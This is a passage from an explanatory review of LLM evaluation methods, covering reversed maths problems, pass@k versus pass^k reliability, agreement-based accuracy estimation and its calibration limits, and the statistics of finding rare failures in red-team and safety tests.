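Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models is overfitted to standard text. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because a model must decode a scrambled problem before it can solve the mathematics. Mixing up the characters may make the question unrecoverable for a model, since a token often covers several characters. Decoding also uses output tokens, and a response that reached the limit of 32,000 counted as wrong. All the models did fairly well with the changed words, which leave the text readable. The models therefore seem able to do the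 mathematics in a changed layout as long as they can still read the problem.

In a second experiment, which needed no decoding, the researchers put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, got that problem right less often than when it appeared alone. A model's answer distribution for a question can therefore depend on what it has just worked on, and sampling the question in isolation would not show this.

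### Running a problem backwards

Deeper changes are harder to produce in bulk because somebody has to work out the new answers. An earlier benchmark, *MATH-Perturb* (2025), used human annotators for this. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs less work. It hides one of the numbers in a problem, supplies the original answer as a fact and asks for the hidden number, so the correct answer is already in the original text. Henry's problem would become the one above, where the reader knows that the stops are 25 miles apart and has to find the length of the trip. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each problem in natural language, then checked that it had only one solution and didn't reveal the hidden number.

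Each of 20 open-weight models answered every original and reversed problem ten times. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in five of the model families, first on the original problems and then on the reversed ones. AgentCoMa is a benchmark that combines arithmetic with common sense.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AgentCoMa | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 96.6% → 96.5% | 69.0% → 74.2% | 75.0% → 60.5% | 41.8% → 28.9% |
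| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% → 84.7% | 62.2% → 64.5% | 74.9% → 61.9% | 32.1% → 22.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 93.2% → 89.0% | 54.4% → 47.8% | 71.3% → 43.8% | 20.0% → 13.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 95.0% → 96.1% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 59.8% → 56.1% | 16.4% → 43.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 86.5% → 81.8% | 50.4% → 54.1% | 46.8% → 42.5% | 1.1% → 23.2% |

If the models had mostly memorised answers, accuracy should have fallen nearly everywhere. It fell sharply for some models on AgentCoMa, but these five models changed by less than 5 points on GSM8K. On AIME 2025, 14 of the 20 models did better on the reversed problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gains there partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. Another likely reason is that the numbers in the problem text are often small, and so easier to guess than an AIME answer, which can be anything up to 999. Reversal makes some problems easier and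 others harder, so the averages alone can't measure how far a skill carries over.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the majority outcome of the ten samples on each original problem with that on its reversed version. On MATH-500, the majority vote of several models, including some from the Qwen family, was right on some problems only in their original form and on others only when reversed, so average scores stayed similar even though many individual outcomes changed. Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems, which suggests that the failures depend on something about the models' training as well as the difficulty of the problems.

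A model that still solved GSM8K problems after GSM-Symbolic changed their numbers often failed when the same problems were reversed. This would be expected if the model had learned a procedure that works in only one direction, though some of the reversed problems may be harder.

Memorisation had a small but visible effect. On reversed MATH-500 problems, 2.9% of responses gave the answer to the original problem, compared with 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, which are newer and so less likely to have been in the training data. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, ruled out a negative result, and then used false arithmetic to reach 20, the original answer. These rates may overstate the role of memory, because a reversed problem includes the original answer as a given fact, and a model could copy it by mistake.

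### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

So far, the scores have been averages over attempts. Two other scores separate what a model can do at least once from what it does every time. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The first is coverage with k samples, and the second is the probability that all k attempts succeed. A benchmark score is the average of either quantity over the tasks.

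Evaluators have to estimate p from a limited number of samples. If c of n samples are right, the unbiased estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers in six samples, pass@4 is 1, because any four of the six include a right one. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four are entirely right, so pass^4 is 1/3.

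Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different scores:

| Model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

The first model scores lower on pass@4 and higher on pass^4. Voting can't help the first model if it repeats the same wrong answers, but a vote over a few samples would correct nearly all of the second model's errors. A low pass^k can therefore come from occasional slips rather than missing skill. Such slips are easy to fix when the task has a definite answer, but not when each attempt has consequences, such as an agent issuing a refund.

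Unlike agreement, pass^k requires an answer key, but when measured on only one prompt, it gives no more information than agreement does about results on other prompts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues extended pass^k to groups of variants in November 2026. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that are meant to be easy for people, in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one seed prompt, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in an image of a neon sign. Images appear in 79 of the families, and the other 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

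Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and familiar, and that it would be shocking for a leading model to get it wrong. This selection makes the benchmark good at finding weaknesses, but its scores can't be read as error rates on everyday questions, which are probably much lower.

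The strictest score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each prompt had six samples.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family at least once. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had a family pass^4 of 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 had 18.6%. Some of the differences between the leaders could be due to chance, since with 136 families the margin of error for a score of 92.4% is about 4 or 5 points.

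The leading models are considerably more dependable than you would expect from their single-try accuracy if their errors were independent. A family needs 16 right answers, so on that assumption a model that is right about 97% of the time would get a whole family right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The actual figure is 85.8%. For Astra, the same calculation gives 70%, and the actual figure is 92.4%.

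The errors must be concentrated in a few families. Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong but failed 7.6% of families, so a failed family had between four and five wrong answers out of 16 on average. If the errors were independent, the average would have been a little over one. These models make no errors in most families and repeated errors in a small number. Looking for those few families makes more sense than treating every answer as carrying a 3% risk.

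The family score combines repeated attempts with changed prompts, but the figures limit how much each can contribute. For a model with an average accuracy of 97%, pass^4 on single prompts must be between 88.5% (0.97⁴), if every prompt has the same risk of failure, and 97%, if each prompt is either always right or always wrong. The top models' family score was 85.8%, so requiring all four versions instead of one lowered their score by somewhere between 3 and 11 points. An evaluator who tested only one prompt from each family would have missed those failures, however many samples they took. A more direct test would be to take the prompts answered correctly in all six samples and count how often another prompt in the same family fails.

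Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects 23%. Longer reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text. So many of these models' remaining failures on close variants come from misreading the image, because a new layout changes what the model has to see even when the logic stays the same.

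At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, below that of the top five models. This weakens the idea that people are normally perfectly consistent on these questions. People would not necessarily do worse than those models on the family score, though, because a careless slip by one rater is different from a repeated failure to see what is in a picture.

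### Agents that succeed once but not every time

The gap between one success and repeated success matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, its errors are independent and it can't correct them, its success rate falls below one half at 23 steps. The clustering in Humanity's First Exam suggests that real failure rates would vary more from task to task than this calculation implies, and agents can sometimes notice and undo a mistake. That benchmark also excludes tools and multi-step work, so the effect on agents has to be measured separately.

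Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, from the same group as the work by Rabanser and colleagues on agent reliability, compares pass@k (success on at least one of k runs) with pass^k (success on all k). It uses GAIA, a set of open-ended questions for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Every model tested had a substantial gap between the two measures, so agents that can complete a task often fail when they try it again. The agents chose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next but varied the order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely.

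Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. These reliability gains were moderate on structured tasks and almost absent on open-ended ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also grew more slowly than their accuracy. "Reliability" here includes safety, resistance to faults and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. Agents already handled technical faults well, so they had little room to improve there. They differed much more in how well they handled paraphrased instructions.

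Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University suggest that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Their outcome score may also contribute. It is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts scores 0.64 and one that succeeds on 60% scores 0.04. A model's score could therefore fall as it starts to succeed at a task it used to fail. Slow growth in this score is compatible with real progress, whereas pass^k rises whenever p does. The gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore stronger evidence that agents are unreliable, though it too can widen for a while as a model goes from never solving a task to solving it sometimes.

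## Whether agreement can estimate accuracy in a new domain

The third premise also covers larger changes than new numbers or layouts, such as a new subject, language or type of task. In a new domain, an evaluator often has plenty of questions but no answer key, so it would be very useful to estimate a model's accuracy from its agreement on those questions. A 2021 theorem shows that this can be done if the model's answer probabilities are calibrated on the new questions, but checking their calibration requires the missing answer key. In recent tests on small language models, agreement was close to accuracy on mathematics but much less well calibrated on factual questions.

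### When disagreement equals error

The theorem began as an observation about image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on the same images with different random seeds, then counted how often the two networks labeled new images differently. If each network is wrong on a share ε of the images, their disagreement can range from zero, when they make identical errors, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. The measured disagreement was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of images and disagreed on 30.7%.

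To explain this, Jiang and colleagues consider the ensemble of all networks that the training process could produce. The ensemble's probability for an answer is the share of networks that give it. The ensemble is calibrated in aggregate if, among all the answers to which it gives probability q, a share q are right. This includes every answer, not just the most popular one for each image. They prove that if the ensemble is calibrated in this sense, the expected disagreement between two networks equals the expected error of one.

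*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) simplified the proof, which is easiest to follow in terms of agreement and accuracy.

1. Let n(q) be the average number of answers per question that have probability q, and let r(q) be the share of those answers that are right.
2. A randomly chosen network picks each of these answers with probability q, so a share n(q)q of all picks have probability q.
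3. A second network makes the same pick with probability q. The chance that two networks agree is therefore Σ n(q)q².
4. The pick is right with probability r(q), so accuracy is Σ n(q)q r(q).
5. Calibration in aggregate means that r(q) = q for every q, which makes the two sums equal.

If the ensemble is not calibrated, agreement exceeds accuracy by Σ n(q)q(q − r(q)). This gap is at most Σ n(q)|q − r(q)|, which measures how far the ensemble is from calibration. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, this limit was three to four times the actual gap.

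The networks' disagreement rate matched their error rate only on average. On many individual images it was higher, and on many others it was lower, but the differences nearly cancelled.

### Repeated samples from one model

The theorem also applies to a single model that gives probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues note. For a language model, the answer distribution replaces the ensemble, and two samples replace the two networks. The theorem then uses pairwise agreement, the chance that two samples match, or Σ_a P(a | x)². This is usually lower than the agreement discussed so far. In the first set of ten samples at the start, six gave 25, three gave 40 and one gave 45. Agreement was 0.6, but only 18 of the 45 possible pairs matched, so pairwise agreement was 0.4. Pairwise agreement estimates the accuracy of one sample, not of a majority vote.

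Kirsch and Gal point out that agreement can differ from accuracy even when the leading answer is calibrated. Suppose a model always splits its samples 60/40 between two answers. The leading answer is right on 60% of questions, so its calibration error is zero. On the other 40%, the model never gives the right answer. Pairwise agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but the accuracy of one sample is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This can easily happen with open-ended questions, where nothing guarantees that the right answer is among the samples.

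Lowering the sampling temperature also raises agreement without giving the model any new knowledge. Near zero, two samples almost always match, so the theorem's calibration condition can hold only if the model is almost always right. Evaluators therefore can't call a model calibrated without specifying both the questions and the sampling settings.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this use of sampling assumes what they call sampling faithfulness, meaning that the spread of a model's samples matches its uncertainty about the answer. They tested whether agreement behaves like a coherent probability by giving a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model two-step questions. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model given the answer to the first step should be at least as confident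 on the second step as on the whole question. On 31% of questions, agreement was higher on the whole question. They took only 16 samples per question, so noise probably accounts for some of these cases.

### A shift that agreement cannot detect

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model gives one of them with probability 0.8. The model is equally consistent in a familiar domain and a new one, but its favoured answer is right on 80% of questions in the familiar domain and only 40% in the new one.

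| | Familiar domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Accuracy of one sample | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| Accuracy of a large vote | 0.80 | 0.40 |

An evaluator who relied on agreement would estimate 68% accuracy in both domains, which is 24 points too high for the new one.

Kirsch and Gal object that the method is circular because it is meant to estimate accuracy without labels, but it is valid only if the model is calibrated on the new data, and measuring calibration requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test data resembles the training data.

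To test whether calibration holds under domain shift, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken images of the same ten classes from another collection. All three of their measures of calibration error were higher on CINIC-10. On both test sets, calibration also worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The theorem's condition is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when disagreement ought to be a useful warning. Kirsch and Gal conclude that an evaluator who has the labels to check calibration might as well use them to measure accuracy.

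An evaluator can also combine labels with agreement, but the benefit depends on calibration. The evaluator could label a random sample of the new questions, scoring each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and find the average gap between an answer's chance of recurring and its score. This gap could then be used to correct the average agreement across all the questions. In the example's familiar domain, 74 labels used this way would give the same precision as 100 labels alone. In the new domain, the method would need about 139 labels to match that precision, so the evaluator would do better to use labels alone.

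The equality holds under some shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. When the networks had already trained on a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the twelve moves from one style to another. The exceptions, which could be found only with labels, were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

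### Agreement-on-the-line

A later method uses the change in agreement between domains instead of treating the level of agreement as an estimate of accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 domain shifts, nearly all in image classification. The method needs at least three networks, labelled data from the familiar domain and unlabelled data from the new one.

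1. Measure each network's accuracy in the familiar domain.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees in the familiar domain and in the new one.
3. Fit a line, Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement) + b. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the relationship straighter.
4. If the pairs lie close to the line, apply the same a and b to each network's familiar accuracy to predict its accuracy in the new domain.

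For satellite images from other places and times, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121. By this line, a network with 60% accuracy on familiar images should get about 55% on the new ones, compared with 53% by the line fitted to the networks' true accuracies.

| New data | Fit of accuracy line (R²) | Fit of agreement line (R²) | Average error of the line method | Average error of raw agreement |
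|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated CIFAR-10 test set | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Cancer tissue from other laboratories | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship. In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so an evaluator would have had a warning without labels. Raw agreement from one domain doesn't provide this check.

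These results partly agree with Kirsch and Gal's experiment, in which error also rose almost linearly with disagreement, but with a constant offset. The offset breaks the original equality between error and disagreement, but a fitted line can still account for it. Baek and colleagues' method doesn't require calibrated networks, but it relies on an observed regularity that nobody has proved. If every network applied the same mistaken rule in a new domain, accuracy would fall while agreement stayed high, so the line would predict no loss.

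The regularity also depends on how the models differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested it on language models including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned the models to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested them on other text such as Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. With a varied set of models, the line method's estimates were off by an average of 3.6% of the true score on both the reviews and the posts, compared with about 26% for raw agreement.

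When all the models were fine-tuned from one base model, the method worked best if each started with a different random output layer. For GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the method's error was 6.3% with different output layers, 10.3% when the models differed only in the order of their training examples, and 16.2% when each trained on a different tenth of the data. Models that are too alike make the same mistakes, so their agreement falls less than their accuracy does in a new domain.

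The method failed on checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, when the researchers prompted them without fine-tuning. It therefore probably would not work for repeated samples from one prompted model, which all come from the same weights, although none of these experiments tested that case.

### Calibration belongs to a model and a set of questions

A calibration score on one benchmark is weak evidence of calibration on another, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a benchmark. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in every answer on a test that is half arithmetic and half law. If it gets 95% of the arithmetic and 65% of the law right, its overall calibration is perfect, but on the law questions alone it is overconfident by 15 points. Matta and colleagues argue that calibration always describes a confidence score together with a distribution of questions. They point out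 that even a perfectly calibrated score is badly calibrated on the subset of questions the model gets wrong. Nobody could pick out that subset in advance, but the same problem arises for subsets that evaluators can identify, such as topics or difficulty levels.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much calibration varies across four sets of open-ended questions. Their confidence score is 1 when all of a model's samples have the same meaning and falls as the meanings spread out. They also trained the models on one of the sets, HotpotQA, rewarding right answers that matched each other and wrong answers that didn't. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after this training.

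| Test set | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used for training) | 0.29 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.12 |
| TriviaQA | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.09 |
| MS MARCO | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
| NQ-Open | 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.09 |

Before the training, Llama's calibration error was almost four times as high on HotpotQA as on TriviaQA, though both ask for facts. An evaluator who had checked only TriviaQA would have trusted Llama's agreement on HotpotQA far too much. The training cut Llama's error by two thirds on HotpotQA but by only 7% to 21% on the other datasets. It cut Qwen's error by roughly half or more on every dataset, so how well calibration transfers depends on the model as well as the domain.

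### Moving confidence between languages and subjects

Zollo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether agreement can estimate a language model's accuracy. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, measuring how often 100 samples matched a separately drawn answer. Averaged over a dataset, this is essentially pairwise agreement. The difference between this average and accuracy can't exceed the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gaps across confidence bins, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall difference. The ECE averaged 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on question answering. For a typical model in the study, agreement would therefore have differed from accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points in mathematics, but might have differed by as much as 14 in question answering.

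Agreement also estimated accuracy well across languages. Its ECE averaged 0.045 on mathematics problems in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian, with the languages divided into groups such as Romance and non-Romance. All eight have a great deal of text online, so the result may not apply to languages with much less.

Taking 100 samples per question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a small predictor to estimate, from a single response, how likely another response is to match it. They trained it on pairs of responses, without an answer key. When they applied the predictor to a different mathematics dataset, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.046 to 0.095, barely better than the 0.101 from the model's own token probabilities. Between question-answering datasets, its ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.157, still well below the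 0.290 from token probabilities. Althoubi likewise found that learned combinations of confidence signals failed outside the domain in which they were learned.

The predictor's confidence is mathematically guaranteed to approach the model's true rate of agreement as the number of training questions grows. The guarantee does not cover whether the answers are correct, and it no longer applies when the questions come from a different distribution.

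### Confidence trained with an answer key

Training with correct answers helps but doesn't remove the problem. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) trained two models to state a numerical confidence before and after reasoning, using 30,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Stated confidence is different from agreement, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a useful test of how well calibration transfers to new domains when the training data has labels. The table gives the ECE of the final confidence before and after training.

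| Test set | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (same kind as in training) | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.137 → 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.248 → 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.298 → 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.887 → 0.399 |

The training improved calibration on every test set, and for the larger model the improvement carried over almost perfectly to GPQA. SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, was much harder. The smaller model got 5% of those questions right, but judging from the figures, its average confidence was between 25% and 35%.

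Good calibration on mathematics didn't predict good calibration on factual questions. In one comparison, Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets for the two confidence estimates. On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was 0.024 with the swapped targets and 0.028 with the original ones. On SimpleQA, it was 0.529 with the swapped targets and 0.296 with the original ones. Someone choosing between the two versions by their ECE on mathematics would have picked the one that was far more overconfident on factual questions.

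Another method in the study, which trained the larger model to state its confidence only before reasoning, shows how this can happen. On mathematics, the model's accuracy was 83% and its ECE was 0.023. But its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. If the model had reported 83% every time, it would have looked perfectly calibrated on mathematics but been off by 78 points on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5%. Its measured error on SimpleQA was 76 points.

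The theory that learning to predict text keeps base models calibrated suggests that the riskiest new domains are those that hardly appear in the training data. To apply the theory to a particular test set, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that similar questions make up a reasonably large part of that data. Miscalibration on a rare subject barely raises the training loss, so there is little reason to expect agreement to match accuracy there.

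## Rare and adversarial inputs that a test set misses

The fourth premise of the argument from agreement to capability is that the tested inputs include those where the model fails. But a subject that hardly appears in a model's training data is often missing from its test set too, so nobody may have tried the questions on which agreement is least trustworthy. A few hundred prompts without a failure are good evidence against failures that affect more than about 1% of inputs, but almost no evidence against much rarer ones. Methods for looking beyond the test set either depend on strong assumptions about the untested inputs or find failures without measuring how common they are.

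An evaluator can be surprised by three kinds of input:

- **Rare in training:** The model has had little practice with inputs of this kind, so it is more likely to fail on them. They may still be common in use. A horse-racing website might get questions in furlongs all day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give such shifts as one reason to study failures that almost never occur in training.
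- **Rare in the test set:** The model may handle these inputs well or badly, but the evaluator is unlikely to find out.
- **Adversarial:** Someone chose the input because it produces an error. Its frequency in ordinary use is then a poor guide, because that person can submit it as often as they like.

### What a test with no failures shows

Call an input failing if the model's most common answer to it is wrong, and let f be the share of failing inputs among all those the model will meet. If the evaluator draws n test prompts independently and at random from those inputs, the chance that none of them is a failing input is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

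(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

| Share of inputs that fail | Chance of no failure in 300 prompts | In 3,000 prompts | In 30,000 prompts | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | 0% | 1,000 |
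| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% | 100 |

If one input in 10,000 fails, a test of 300 prompts will include no failures 97% of the time, but a million uses will produce about 100.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests, which count harmful responses rather than wrong answers. Kaur argues that clean results, in which no harmful responses are found, are stronger evidence than some critics think. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But if the two candidate rates are 0.005% and 0.01%, the ratio is only 1.03, so a clean result barely favours the lower rate.

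### Why 6,400 responses can be 100 tests

Suppose an evaluator takes 64 samples on each of 100 prompts, and all 6,400 responses are right. Putting n = 6,400 into the formula gives a limit of about 0.05%, but the evaluator has tested only 100 inputs, so the share of failing inputs could still be near 3%. If the model always failed on 3% of inputs, 100 random prompts would include none of them 4.8% of the time, however many samples the evaluator took of each.

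For any tested prompt, 64 right answers in 64 samples rule out an error probability above about 4.6%. More samples can also expose prompts on which the model fails only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five samples per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150, counting unsafe responses as failures. The overall failure rate hardly changed, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. One would expect this if the model fails on many prompts about 1% of the time, since five samples would miss such a prompt 95% of the time and 150 would catch it 78% of the time.

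However, some of the extra failures may be grading errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 responses, the automatic grader's verdict matched theirs on only 80%. With 150 responses per prompt, even a grader that wrongly failed one good response in 1,000 would flag 14% of prompts whose responses were all good.

Published results don't always make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites a model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card didn't include the number of failed responses. Readers could estimate how many prompts were risky, but not how often a user would get a bad response.

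Different prompts may also fail together. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, made by filling in each of 20 templates 25 times. If a failure affects every version of a template, the test amounts to 20 independent trials, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 14%, compared with 0.6% for 500 unrelated prompts. With a milder correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one, by the formula for effective sample size. Evaluators can sometimes estimate this correlation in advance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found that public results from a handful of earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new evaluation on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks.

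### When real questions differ from the test

The 3/n limit applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the prompts. Suppose 5% of real questions are in furlongs and the test contains none. Even after a million correct answers, the model could still fail on every furlong question, which would make its failure rate in use 5%. More generally, if a share w of real inputs belongs to kinds that are absent from the test, a clean result limits the failure rate in use to about

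w + (1 − w) × 3/n.

Adding test prompts can't bring this below w, and the evaluator usually doesn't know w. Kaur states formally that a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption that links the test inputs to the inputs in use.

Test prompts drawn at random from records of real use are more likely to resemble the prompts a model will get later. They can still become unrepresentative as people learn what the model can do and find new uses for it. Selecting prompts for difficulty, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam, makes the test harder than everyday use, so it tends to overstate the everyday error rate. Someone looking for errors will also adapt to the model, so past questions are a poor guide to what that person will try next.

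### Testing more of the inputs that are likely to fail

Importance sampling lets an evaluator study rare inputs without waiting for them to turn up. The evaluator deliberately tests too many of the suspicious inputs, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) equal 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

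failure rate = Σ_x p(x)F(x) = Σ_x q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

Suppose one real question in 10,000 uses furlongs, and the model fails on half of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate is then 0.005%. In a random sample of 300 questions, the evaluator would see no failures 98.5% of the time. If furlong questions instead make up half of the 300, about 75 will fail. Each failure is then weighted by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate is 75 × 0.0002/300 = 0.005%, the true rate. But to do this, the evaluator has to suspect that furlongs cause failures and know how common they are.

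Wu and Hilton tested whether software could find the suspicious inputs automatically. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next word. They chose tokens that were the top choice for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

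Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the target token, using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing the input would affect that token's score. Two other methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the extremes. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

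Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no such input for the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of zero. They used multilevel splitting instead, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw a set of ordinary cases and score how close each is to the target event.
2. Keep the closest ones, such as the top tenth, and create new variations of them that are at least as close.
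3. Repeat until some cases reach the target.
4. Multiply the shares that survived each round. Five rounds that each keep a tenth give a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Their version varies the model's internal values rather than its input text. It had less bias than the best earlier method of this type on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. The earlier method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimating a risk was much worse than overestimating it.

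Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to twelve much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed as few as 200 model responses to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long output. They created the prompts by using another language model to help convert random numbers into tokens, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which model they used. They therefore advise against reading the results as rates in real use. Splitting also needs a graded measure of closeness to failure, such as output length, so a simple right-or-wrong mark isn't enough.

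Some newer methods look for rare outputs on a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) direct more of the sampling to partly written responses that seem likely to end in the rare output. Both methods make repeated sampling more efficient, but neither increases the number of inputs tested.

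### Forecasting from test scale to deployment scale

Repeated sampling can provide evidence about untested prompts if near-failures follow a regular pattern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such a pattern to predict the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output.
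2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
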